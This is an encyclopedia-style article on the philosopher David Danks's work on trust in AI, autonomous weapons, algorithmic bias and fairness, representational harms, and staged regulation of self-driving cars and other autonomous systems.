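# David Danks on trust, autonomy and responsible AI policy

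## Who is David Danks, and what does he mean by trusting an AI system?

David Danks is a philosopher, cognitive scientist and machine-learning researcher who works on when people should trust artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how society should govern them. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2001. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University until 2021, where he headed the philosophy department for part of that time, and then returned to San Diego as a professor of data science and philosophy. In January 2026 he moved to the University of Virginia. He has also advised the US government as a member of its National AI Advisory Committee.

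Danks's early research examined how to infer causes from data and how people infer them in ordinary life. His book *Unifying the Mind* (2014) treats mental representations as graphical models, which are networks of variables joined by lines that show which depend on which. In his work on trust, partly supported by an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, he likewise asks both an ethical question, what would justify trust in a machine, and a psychological one, how people come to understand another's behaviour.

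Danks wants engineers to face ethical questions while they design a system. In an interview with a student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily (*David Danks — professor of AI ethics and philosophy — arrives at the University*, 2026), he described engineers who admit that their products raise such questions but say that dealing with them is not their job, since nobody taught them how. In his view, each step, from collecting data to interpreting outputs, involves a judgement about who benefits. An ethics review at the end would come after most of those judgements.

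### Prediction and understanding

Danks uses "trust" to mean a willingness to rely on a person or system, and so to risk harm from it, because of what one expects of it. A system is trustworthy if it has features that justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Trust and trustworthiness don't always coincide, since doctors may ignore a good diagnostic program or rely on a poor one. An autonomous system identifies what situation it is in and chooses its behaviour accordingly, without a person doing either for it.

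Whether trust survives a surprise depends on where the expectations come from. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, an article for the website The Conversation, Danks (2016) compared his trust in his computer with his trust in his wife. He trusts the computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, and he stops trusting it when it starts to surprise him. His wife sometimes surprises him too, but he still trusts her because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

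LaRosa and Danks (2018), in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, called these attitudes behavioural trust and understanding trust. Behavioural trust rests on beliefs about what the other party will do in familiar conditions. If a car has started every morning, its owner expects it to start tomorrow, even if she knows nothing about engines. Such trust offers no guidance in a truly new situation. Understanding trust rests on beliefs about why the other party acts as it does, which carry over to new situations. A person can have either kind or both.

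Autonomy makes behavioural trust hard to get, because people want autonomous systems partly for their ability to find good courses of action that nobody foresaw. Danks's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that no human player would have made. It is doubtful how much unpredictability this example shows. Anyone who had followed AlphaGo's games could predict that it would play well, even though nobody could predict its moves, and often that is the only prediction a user wants. Danks's point is stronger for conditions that a system's record doesn't cover. Good results support expectations about similar conditions, but people also use autonomous systems in conditions that no designer listed.

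People have difficulty forming understanding trust in a machine because they interpret its reasons as they would another person's. They can easily read one another's reasons because they think in roughly similar ways, but the same habit misleads them about machines. Most drivers who see a ball roll into the road slow down because a child may follow it, but a self-driving car's software might register only an obstacle to steer around. Passengers who misunderstood the car's reasons would not correct their mistake by watching it for longer. Designers could build systems that reason in human ways so that people could interpret them. Danks thought this would take a massive change in research and development, because machine learning had made its great gains by dropping the requirement to work as people do.

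### Whose goals and whose values

In two later talks, Danks considered the person who does the trusting. In *The Value of Trustworthy AI*, he argued that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, depending on a person's goals and how she interacts with the system. If so, we can't say whether a system is trustworthy without specifying for whom and for what purpose. The talk's abstract appears in *Invited talks* (2019), from AIES, a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society. In *Trust, AI, and (Societal) Values*, Danks (2021) gave the truster's values a critical role. He also extended the account from individuals to groups, using the example of what a medical community, rather than a single doctor, would need to trust a diagnostic system.

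LaRosa and Danks illustrate the role of values with the case of patients who take lithium for bipolar disorder. These patients need weekly blood tests because the drug can build up to harmful levels, and many find the tests a burden. A doctor who insists on them is competent and is acting for the patient's good, but a patient who puts convenience first will judge that the doctor has the wrong values and may trust her less. More information about the doctor's reasons would not resolve this disagreement, because the patient already understands them well enough.

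Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, turned this side of the account into arithmetic. They credit an earlier presentation by Danks and Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, with the idea that trust has a dimension of reliability and a dimension of knowledge. In their model, the trust that agent A places in agent B for some action is a weighted sum of a score for B's past record and a score for what A knows about B. For the knowledge score they count values:

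A's value-based trust in B = |V_A ∩ V_B| − |V_A ⊥ V_B|

V_A and V_B are the sets of values that A and B bring to the action. The ∩ expression counts the values they share, and the ⊥ expression counts A's values that conflict with any of B's. Suppose A holds the values a, b, c and d, while B holds a, b, e, f and g, and c conflicts with both e and f. They share two values and one of A's is in conflict, so A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1. Two of B's values, e and f, are in conflict, so B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0. Trust therefore need not be mutual, even when both parties have the same facts. If A has never dealt with B, there is no record to count, and A's trust depends entirely on values.

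The model gives every value equal weight, so agreement about style could cancel a conflict about safety. It also assumes that programmers have explicitly specified each agent's values, whereas Danks thinks the difficult part is finding out what a machine in effect values.

### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) applied the account to war, where misplaced trust can get people killed. They considered a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator, responds to changes in its surroundings and makes plans that extend beyond its immediate goal. In the slides for a related talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they described such weapons as a near-future technology.

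A soldier needs only behavioural trust in ordinary equipment such as a vehicle, which has to be predictable and reliable and works for purely mechanical reasons. Her trust in a comrade has to go deeper. Battlefield conditions change quickly and no training can cover them all, so she depends on knowing what her comrade values and how he thinks. An autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. It can do new things in familiar conditions and adapt to unfamiliar ones, which makes its next action hard to predict from its last. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so the usual vocabulary of reasons may fail to describe it, particularly if it learns. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview with the technology magazine Increment, Danks gave the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know in advance how the robot will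 move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile.

Roff and Danks concluded, paradoxically, that for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust. To use such a weapon ethically, soldiers would need to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions. This requirement is in tension with the claim that such machines have no human beliefs. The tension is smaller if soldiers need only the knowledge Danks described to Increment, which is what the system prioritises and which actions it can take, because an engineer could describe both without assuming that the weapon has a mind.

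Soldiers had no way of gaining even this knowledge, Roff and Danks argued, because military purchasing, training and deployment did not provide for it. Armed forces had routines for equipment, which only has to work reliably, and routines for building trust among people, but none for a machine that falls between the two. The slides set out three possible changes:

- a specialist handler for the weapon, on the model of soldiers who work with military animals
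- joint training with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions
- a new process of development and purchase, so that everyone involved understands the weapon and its uses

Roff and Danks suggested that armies might need all three, since each has gaps that the others would have to fill. With a handler, only one person understands the weapon, and the rest of the unit has to trust that person. Joint training helps more of the unit understand the weapon, but low-stakes missions differ from battle in the ways that make trust difficult, and a weapon that keeps learning may later behave differently than it did in training.

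Militaries have a selfish reason to care about trust. Danks told Increment that in Western forces, the person who deploys an autonomous weapon answers for its failures, so commanders will avoid one they do not trust. Official guidance has since moved in a similar direction. A British discussion card, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, links the 2018 paper to a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive that requires suitably qualified staff, understandable designs and continuous assessment. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, still found the US purchasing system slow and out of step with the people who have to use what it buys.

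Researchers have also begun to measure the two forms of trust separately. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) did so in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, using three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public and varying how much autonomy the machine had. Testing whether either form of trust matches a weapon's real reliability would also require a record of the weapon's errors to compare with the survey answers.

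### What people need to know about a system

If trust in an autonomous system depends on understanding, it matters what sort of understanding people need. According to a common argument, anyone who wants accuracy should be ready to give up on understanding, because the best model that people can understand cannot outperform the best of all the models that could do the job, and will often do worse.

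In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argued that accuracy and intelligibility, their general word for how far people can understand a system, have value only because they help people reach their goals. They rejected the assumption that accuracy is everyone's goal. Because people have different goals, they need to know different things. Zhou and Danks worked through the example of a face-recognition system.

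| Group | Typical goal | What they need to know about face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Affectees, such as a person whom the system identifies | To know how the outcome bears on their own lives | Which changes in appearance, lighting or camera would have altered the result |
| Users, who run the system on images | To use the results well | What an identification means, and in which conditions the system performs acceptably |
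| Engineers, who build or modify it | To repair, improve or adapt it | The learning algorithm, the training data and later adjustments |

Affectees can get the knowledge they need without learning a system's inner workings. Someone can know that a program returns x² − y² without knowing whether it squares the numbers first or multiplies x + y by x − y. Testers can find such input-output relations even in a deep neural network by changing the inputs and watching the results. Engineers need to know the actual causal process, which people could almost never follow in deep networks in 2020. Since only engineers need to know that process, a company can tell users and affectees what they need to know without revealing trade secrets.

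For trust, the users' row matters most. A user who knows only a system's success rate cannot tell whether the next case falls inside the range where that rate holds. Knowing what the system is for and where it stops working lets a user refuse to use it outside those limits, but a soldier with an autonomous weapon lacks this knowledge.

Zhou and Danks accepted that, on their view, a false statement can make a system more intelligible. A simplified description does no harm if its errors concern only conditions that the user never meets, and it may be easier to act on than the full truth. This is reasonable for a tool with a fixed job, but riskier for a system that moves between changing conditions, because nobody can say beforehand which conditions the user will never meet. Their treatment of affectees is also rather narrow. They reasoned that affectees control at most their own inputs to the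 system, but a person who wants to challenge a wrongful identification in court may also need to know about the training data.

### Patients, doctors and machines

An AI system can alter trust between people even when nobody asks whether they trust the system. LaRosa and Danks studied this effect in medicine. A doctor knows so much more than her patients that they usually cannot predict what she will do, so their trust has to be understanding trust. At a first meeting, that trust comes from her role. People trust a mechanic at a garage in the same way, because they assume the garage would not employ someone without the skills.

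LaRosa and Danks traced three sources of this trust and how AI might affect each. A medical licence certifies the doctor's skill and values, but it does not cover a task that she hands to a machine, so the machine needs some approval of its own. The doctor's social role marks her as someone with special knowledge, a standing that falls if patients come to see her as a button-pusher but may rise if they see her as an expert user of advanced tools. The patient's own experience improves if the system catches errors and worsens if the doctor passes on its false alarms. The same system can both strengthen and weaken trust. People often tell a computer things they would hide from a person, such as skipped medication, so a monitoring program may lead to better treatment, but it may also replace the conversations through which a doctor comes to know her patient.

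LaRosa and Danks therefore left the net effect to empirical research. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* is more pessimistic and warns that making patients rely on AI for medical decisions could produce a deficit of trust in clinical relationships. To guard against such losses, LaRosa and Danks proposed that an independent body oversee doctors' training in the AI they use. They also wanted patients to give "educated consent", which requires a conversation about the system and not just information. Until the profession accepts a system as the standard of care, they wanted doctors to offer a human alternative. These rules are demanding, and LaRosa and Danks admitted this of educated consent in particular. They offered no data on how much trust the rules would protect.

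### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He allowed that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But trust also exposes a person to betrayal. A computer that will not start may disappoint its owner, but it has not betrayed her. Trust involves a belief about the other party's motives too. Some theories require the trusted party to act out of goodwill, while others require it to honour a commitment and be open to blame if it fails. AI feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan also worried that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the companies that make and use it.

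Danks uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter that is awkward for his own account. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know what he will do and why, which seems to be all that "understanding trust" requires, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him. Danks could answer with his later claim about values, since the women do not share the employer's priorities and can see that he would stop treating them well if the threat of sanctions ended. That answer makes shared values part of trust itself, which the simpler contrast between knowing what someone will do and knowing why does not.

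Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, replied that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core. In both cases the truster is vulnerable and uncertain, and the trusted party has to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust between people also involves motives and obligations, while trust in AI also requires features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may score very well in tests and still do much worse on dark skin, because the test images included too little of it. Ryan could accept all these requirements and still ask why meeting them should be called trust. Zanotti and colleagues conceded that a different word was possible, but defended "trust" because of what the two relationships have in common.

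Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, instead treated AI as a complex system embedded in an organisation. They called it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation and gives public evidence of both. They applied this only to systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, so it would not cover automatic braking in a car. Their position is closer to Ryan's than it first appears, because he also allowed that people can trust organisations. In his example, eBay users trust the company and merely rely on its algorithms. He and they disagree about whether the software is part of what one trusts.

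If Ryan is right, Danks can't literally compare a weapon to a comrade. A soldier could not have interpersonal trust in a machine, however well she understood it, and should instead trust the people who built, tested and deployed it. Most of Danks's other claims would still hold if they were about reliance instead of trust. A person can rely on a system because of its record or because she understands what it prioritises, but only that understanding helps her when conditions change. The case for better military training would stand, as would the analysis of what users, engineers and affectees need to know. The work on medicine would hardly be affected, because it is about protecting a patient's trust in a doctor.

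## When is a biased algorithm a problem, and what can be done about it?

A system may work well enough for most people to rely on it and still treat some of them unfairly, which is usually called algorithmic bias. Danks wrote about it with Alex John London, a fellow philosopher at Carnegie Mellon. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that people used the term for so many different things that it had little coherent meaning, and that no single remedy could fit them all.

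### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, such as the true rate of a disease in a population, or it may be moral, legal or of some other kind. In the US figures they used, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are biased by the standard of the general population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how the present one came about, which the percentages don't show. But employers have a history of discriminating against women and not against men, so a shortage of women is stronger evidence of discrimination than a shortage of men.

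The same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Suppose a health service wants an algorithm to help decide who gets care, but its records come from years in which one group got less care than it should have. An algorithm that matched the records exactly would be statistically unbiased, but it would prolong the injustice. Danks and London pointed out that developers could instead train it on data that show the distribution they think is right. The algorithm would then be statistically biased but morally unbiased, because it would depart from the unjust pattern in the records.

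### Five sources of bias

Danks and London sorted biases by where they enter a system, beginning with the training data. If a company wants to sell a self-driving car across the United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh, the car will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs and apply them in places where customs differ. The car may have no bias by the standard of Pittsburgh's traffic. Buyers may not suspect a problem, because developers often keep their training data secret.

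Another source of bias is focus, the choice of information that an algorithm uses. The law forbids using certain facts, such as a person's race, in certain decisions. If such a fact helps to predict the outcome, developers must either use it and deviate from the legal standard or ignore it and deviate from the statistical standard.

Bias can also come from the processing itself, often because developers want it there. Some estimation methods are deliberately biased to give steadier results from small samples. If two of a small clinic's three surgical patients have complications, the raw rate is 67%, but a statistician might pull her estimate towards the national average because three patients are too few to give a reliable rate. This biases her estimates towards the average but makes them vary much less from one sample to the next. Danks and London also include ethical restrictions in this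 category, such as a module that stops an autonomous weapon from firing at enemy fighters near a protected historical site.

Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the conditions its developers had in mind. An algorithm that works at a research hospital will probably make worse predictions at a rural clinic, where the patients are different. If it also assumes that the clinic has the hospital's resources, it may allocate care in a morally flawed way. This bias differs from training data bias only in what the developers intended. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh has training data bias if its developers meant it for the whole country, but transfer context bias if they meant it for Pittsburgh and a buyer took it to Texas. A company could therefore pass off its own fault as a customer's misuse by describing its product's purpose more narrowly.

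Finally, interpretation bias occurs when a user, or another part of the system, misreads an algorithm's output. Danks and London imagined a monitoring system that relies on a score for each person's "surveillance value". Danks later contributed to a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), which has a clearer version of the example. In that version, the score measures uncertainty about who someone is, but the monitoring system treats it as the probability that the person is a terrorist. A tourist in a blurred photograph would then look dangerous, even though the algorithm had calculated the score correctly.

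### Whether to correct a bias, and where

Danks and London recommend a response in two steps, the first of which is to decide whether a bias is objectionable all things considered. Some people hold that a self-driving car should treat all lives equally, while others think it may give its passengers extra weight, so somebody will consider the car biased whichever rule its designers choose. Danks and London also describe a hypothetical case in which people would trust such cars only if the cars favoured their passengers, and the cars would prevent many road deaths. Designers might then have an obligation to keep the bias. The case leaves open what say pedestrians should have, since they would bear the extra risk.

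If the bias is objectionable, the next step is to decide where to correct it, which can be at a different point from where it entered. Developers can restrict where the system operates, redesign it or use one bias to offset another. Users can also compensate, for example by not acting on the algorithm's output alone.

A made-up illustration shows how offsetting works. Suppose 30% of the people in a district have an illness, but medical records capture only two thirds of the cases. An algorithm that learns from the records will put the rate at 20%. If its developers know how many cases are missing, they can multiply by 1.5:

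0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20, and 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30

The records are biased and so is the multiplication, but the final estimate is right.

This correction goes wrong if the records miss more cases in one group than in another. For example, the district might have two equally large groups, A and B, and people in B might see doctors less often.

| Group | True rate | Share of cases recorded | Recorded rate | Recorded rate × 1.5 |
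|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5/6 | 25% | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 1/2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Whole district | 30% | 2/3 | 20% | 30% |

The figure for the whole district is still exactly right, so anyone who checked only that figure would think the correction had worked. But a health service that divided its budget by these estimates would give A two thirds more than B for the same amount of illness. Developers could fix this by multiplying A's rate by 1.2 and B's by 2, but they would need to know how many cases the records miss in each group, and UNIDIR warned that developers rarely know the full extent of such mismatches. They would also have to use group membership, which the law may forbid.

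### Gender, postcodes and other proxies

Danks and London described one hard case for which they said they had no definite answer. People typically think that gender is irrelevant to judging how well someone does a job, so an algorithm that uses it to predict performance has a moral bias. But suppose gender is correlated with a hard-to-measure trait, T, that is informative about performance and that employers may use without objection. May the algorithm use gender as a stand-in for T? It would still be using information that it should not use, but only to estimate a legitimate predictor of performance.

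Using the proxy calls for caution, partly because it applies a correlation between groups to a decision about one person. If 60% of women and 40% of men had T, an algorithm that used only gender would rank a woman without T above a man with it. The case for the proxy is also weaker if "hard to measure" just means that measuring T would cost the employer money.

Removing the sensitive fact may not help either. Sina Fazelpour, a philosopher who studies machine learning, and Danks explained in *Algorithmic bias* (2021) that this remedy almost never works, because other facts carry the same information. In the United States, postcodes correlate with race, so an algorithm that uses them can reproduce racial patterns without any record of people's race.

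### Language models as drivers

Some developers now use language models to make driving decisions, hoping the models' general knowledge will help in unusual situations. But the models might also pick up human drivers' biases. One US study found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have similar biases.

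The researchers started with photographs that each showed one pedestrian about to cross in front of a car. They had a model describe each scene in words and deleted any mention of the pedestrian's gender, which gave them 3,157 scenarios. They then made many versions of each scenario that differed only in the pedestrian's stated gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, or a combination of these. Four language models had to decide whether the car should stop.

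Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o nearly always stopped for pedestrians. Qwen-3 had a median stopping rate of about 70%, with large differences between groups. It stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% for women and 10% for paralysed pedestrians. Llama-3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability category. Most of GPT-4o's differences between groups were not statistically significant.

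In Danks and London's taxonomy this is focus bias, because the models' decisions changed when only the description of the pedestrian changed. It may have begun as training data bias, since language models learn from text written by people who share drivers' prejudices, but Yoldas and colleagues did not trace the cause. The result for paralysed pedestrians could have a different explanation, though the danger to them would be the same. A model might infer that a paralysed person cannot be about to cross, even though the scenario describes one who is.

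Yoldas and colleagues also tested four models that work directly from images, using a pool of 23,812 photographs. They could not change the pedestrian and keep the rest of a photograph the same, so they relied on each model's own estimates of the pedestrian's traits, such as skin tone. They compared only scenes in which the model had classed the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and for none of those it classed as dark-skinned. These rates mostly show that the model rarely stopped even when it had classed the car as needing to. Yoldas and colleagues considered this test less robust because other features of the scene could affect the answers.

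None of the models was controlling a car, and most were small, partly because large ones are difficult to run on board. The results are better evidence that this kind of bias exists than of how large it would be on the road. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no personal information, so Yoldas and colleagues suggested filtering it out before the driving model receives the description. They did not test this filter, which might leave in proxies such as clothing. Mistral also stopped less often when the text did not mention gender.

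### Fairness now and fairness later

Fazelpour and Danks added the choice of what to predict to the list of sources of bias. In their example, a university that wants to predict which students will succeed first has to define success. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, first-year grades will make them look weaker than second-year grades would. Bias can also arise after the algorithm is in use. If the university offers help only to students below a certain average, some may let their grades fall to qualify.

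Researchers often respond to bias by choosing a numerical measure of fairness and adjusting the algorithm until it scores well, but reasonable measures conflict. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students in one group will drop out, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, an algorithm flags 80% of the students who will drop out, and 80% of its flags are correct. It performs equally well for both groups on these two measures, but it wrongly flags 20% of the students who would have stayed in the first group (100 of 500) and only 5% in the second (40 of 800). As long as the groups' dropout rates differ, no imperfect algorithm can equalise all three rates, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

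Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if people apply it at a single moment. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, 2022) supports this point with several technical studies, including a model of lending by Liu and colleagues. In that model, loans and defaults affected borrowers' later credit scores. A lender that met a fairness criterion could leave the group it meant to protect better off, no better off or worse off, depending on facts the lender could not learn from its existing data.

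Lipton and colleagues studied algorithms that had to select men and women at equal rates without using their gender. On real data from computer science admissions, the algorithms used an applicant's subfield as a proxy for gender. They favoured applicants in subfields with more women and marked down those in male-dominated subfields, including the women. Dai and colleagues simulated a job market in which only some employers tried to hire equally from two groups. When applicants considered this in choosing where to apply, the fair employers might look no better than the others, even though they hired far more people from the disadvantaged group.

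Fazelpour and colleagues concluded that people should judge the whole course of a policy, including how fast it brings improvement, who suffers on the way, whether it still works if others don't cooperate, and whose view of society shaped the predictions. The political theorist Jon Elster had concluded that people should judge the decision procedure instead, because nobody can foresee the consequences. Fazelpour and colleagues replied that calling a procedure faulty already requires some idea of a good outcome. Their evidence came largely from simplified models, which show that a fairness measure can backfire but not how often it does. They also gave no formula for comparing one course with another, so a lender choosing a policy now still needs some measure and a plan to keep checking its effects.

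### Harms to how people see themselves

An algorithm can harm a loan applicant even if she gets the loan. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, considered an applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but who is approved anyway. She has lost nothing material, but the label may be wrong and may make her think less of herself. Researchers call this a representational harm. Most had defined such harms by visible behaviour, such as stereotyping or demeaning language. Chien and Danks argue that the harm is a change in what people believe, feel or consider possible, and that behaviour is only evidence of it.

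Chien and Danks analysed a conversation in which ChatGPT answered a question about famous football stars by listing only men. A girl who read the list might become less likely to pursue the sport. The list could do this harm without any statistical bias, since it might reflect fairly accurately who is most famous. Chien and Danks thought language models were especially prone to such effects because they tend to give the most typical answer, in fluent prose and without sources, and because their output is so widespread. They suggested showing users several answers, or stories told by people whom the usual accounts leave out, and thought that simply swapping men's and women's names would not be enough.

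A remedy may harm somebody. If a model that always pictured computer scientists as men began to include women, fewer men might imagine themselves in the field. Chien and Danks answered that people should assess harm against a moral baseline rather than the status quo. Men were arguably never entitled to the extra encouragement, so taking it away may be permissible.

Chien and Danks raised questions about how the football conversation might affect a user but did not measure any effects. They listed psychological questionnaires that could help, but few people would fill one in before and after every chat. The 12 practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* often could not use the publicly available tools. Some tools did not measure what the practitioners needed, and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using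 others.

### Does a neutral definition weaken the charge of injustice?

People who call an algorithm biased usually mean that it is unjust. If bias is only deviation from a standard, the word applies to both a racist sentencing tool and a statistician's harmless adjustment. A company accused of discrimination could then reply that every algorithm is biased by some standard.

Danks and London argued that the "bare accusation" of bias is uninformative because it leaves out which norm the algorithm violates, by how much, and whether the violation is objectionable once everything is considered. A critic who specifies these things makes a stronger charge. Fazelpour and Danks applied this to COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people were almost twice as likely as white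 people to have been rated high risk. The program's defenders still called it unbiased. Fazelpour and Danks observed that both sides could be right, because the defenders usually had a statistical standard in mind and the critics a moral one.

This answer works best for critics who can inspect the system. Critics may need training data to identify the source and size of a bias, but developers often do not disclose it, as Danks and London themselves noted. A rule that critics must be specific would therefore favour companies unless the companies also had to open their records.

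Other philosophers have objected to the usual standards themselves. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), fairness metrics come mainly from theories about how to distribute goods, and they miss injustice in the structure of society. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argued in *Proceed with Caution* (2022) that where such injustice exists, leaving decisions to algorithms is unjust, because only human deliberation can establish which cases are relevantly alike. Fazelpour and Danks had already warned against rejecting algorithms altogether, since even a biased one may be better than the human practice it replaces. The neutral definition allows any norm to serve as the standard, including one against structural injustice. But the definition does not require anyone to apply that norm, and a company that chooses its own standards has little reason to pick one its product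 would fail.

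## How should self-driving cars and other autonomous systems be approved?

Governments set safety standards for car equipment such as brakes, and they test people who want to drive. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that neither approach would work for self-driving cars. They wanted regulators to approve these cars in stages, much as they approve new drugs.

### What the existing tests miss

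A performance standard is a pass-or-fail test of a specified function under specified conditions, such as the distance a car needs to stop from a given speed on a dry road. Such tests work for ordinary cars because a human driver makes sure that the conditions are right. With cruise control, the driver decides whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. Even when more advanced versions adjust the speed themselves, the driver decides when to switch them on and has to keep watching the road. A self-driving car has to recognise for itself the conditions it is operating in, such as a clear motorway or a stretch of roadworks, and a test that fixes those conditions in advance doesn't measure this ability.

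The driving test that people take is not enough for approving self-driving cars. The examiner watches a learner on a simple course and assumes that anyone who copes there will cope elsewhere. That is reasonable for people, who have years of experience of the world, but a machine might drive the course perfectly and still fail to recognise a flooded road.

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested writing new performance standards for self-driving cars. London and Danks doubted that anyone could write such a standard for recognising contexts. A regulator would need to know whether the list of possible contexts is complete and which features identify each one. It would also need to know whether the car's sensors can detect those features in all conditions, and how quickly the car recovers from a mistake.

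More recent work suggests that outsiders can test at least part of this ability. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested, and it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Such a test can clearly show that a system drives badly, but a pass would be harder to interpret because it would cover only the situations tested.

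### What a regulator would approve

London and Danks thought regulators should approve an "ensemble" of a vehicle's hardware, its software and the stated limits of its use. The limits specify the environments the vehicle will drive in, how much variation it must cope with and what it should do in each context.

They gave the example of a delivery truck that carries packages from an airport to a few distribution points along controlled roads. Its developers can list the routes and the obstacles it is likely to meet. If the developers want the same truck to deliver to any address in a city, it becomes part of a different ensemble, because it must handle many more contexts. A regulator could approve it for the airport run and refuse it for city deliveries. Any change to the hardware, software or limits would require a new evaluation.

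Written limits would also make it harder for a company to blame transfer context bias for problems that were its own fault, because the regulator would know what use the company originally intended.

### The truck's route to approval

Early-phase testing takes place in simulation and on closed sites, where developers vary the conditions to find out where the truck starts to fail. For instance, if a road on its usual route closes, the truck will need a detour, so the developers must either make it capable of driving other routes or restrict when it may run. This stage produces a model that predicts where the truck will work and where its performance will get worse. The regulator should receive this model and full details of the rest of the ensemble before the truck goes onto public roads.

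London and Danks did not extend the truck example to their later stages, but these would apply in much the same way. In transitional testing, the truck would drive its real routes under close supervision, first in good weather and light traffic, then in harder conditions such as rain or roadworks. The testers would choose these conditions to check the model's predictions and to find contexts missing from the model. Sending the truck out and recording what happened would not be enough. This stage would end when the developers believed that the truck could operate independently on its routes and the regulator agreed.

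Confirmatory testing would then measure the truck's reliability over a longer period in uncontrolled conditions. Trained engineers would supervise it at first and log each intervention so that developers could find and fix the cause. The truck might have to go back for more tests after a fix. The regulator would set benchmarks, such as a number of driving hours without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate, and would approve the truck only for contexts where it met them.

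Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does with drugs, because some problems appear only in wider use. The regulator could require changes to a truck it had already approved. Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* describes an earlier version of the proposal that also had trained human "co-pilots" in the first vehicles to enter real traffic.

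All this would require a powerful agency. It could compel companies to hand over data from every stage of development, though it would have to keep trade secrets confidential. London and Danks hoped this disclosure would increase trust, since the data would help explain why a vehicle behaves as it does. But only the agency would see most of the data, so the public would have to trust the agency. London and Danks also argued that honest developers would benefit from this oversight, because crashes by cheap, unreliable cars could turn people against all self-driving cars.

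They conceded that such an agency would be hard to create. Its benefits would be spread across the public, while the burden would fall on a few developers, who would have a strong reason to oppose it. Those developers might also gain too much influence over the agency once it existed.

### Permissions that can grow or shrink

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, including Danks, 2022) extended the proposal to autonomous systems in general. In dynamic certification, regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts and keep revising the list of what is approved. If something unexpected happens on the road, a system may go back to the laboratory. Testing begins with mathematical models, before anyone has built the system, because changes are cheapest then.

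Their example is a drone that delivers packages in an area where a robot is making deliveries on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. It loses the connection with probability p₁, in which case it must land where it is, and it regains the connection with probability p₂. A crash occurs if the drone is on the ground in the same place as the robot. Bakirtzis and colleagues wrote the drone's task as

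¬Crash U Goal

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the drone must avoid a crash until it reaches its goal. They modelled the area as a grid on which the drone chooses its moves and the robot moves at random.

At first the designers might assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, since both depend on the strength of the signal. The drone's best plan then succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers recalculate with the model. They might then allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this limit while a city failed it, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designers could give the drone a better radio or add signal towers. They could also let it land on roofs, out of the robot's way. It would then succeed whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but it might wait so long for the robot to move that the designers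 would need to add the drone's battery to the model.

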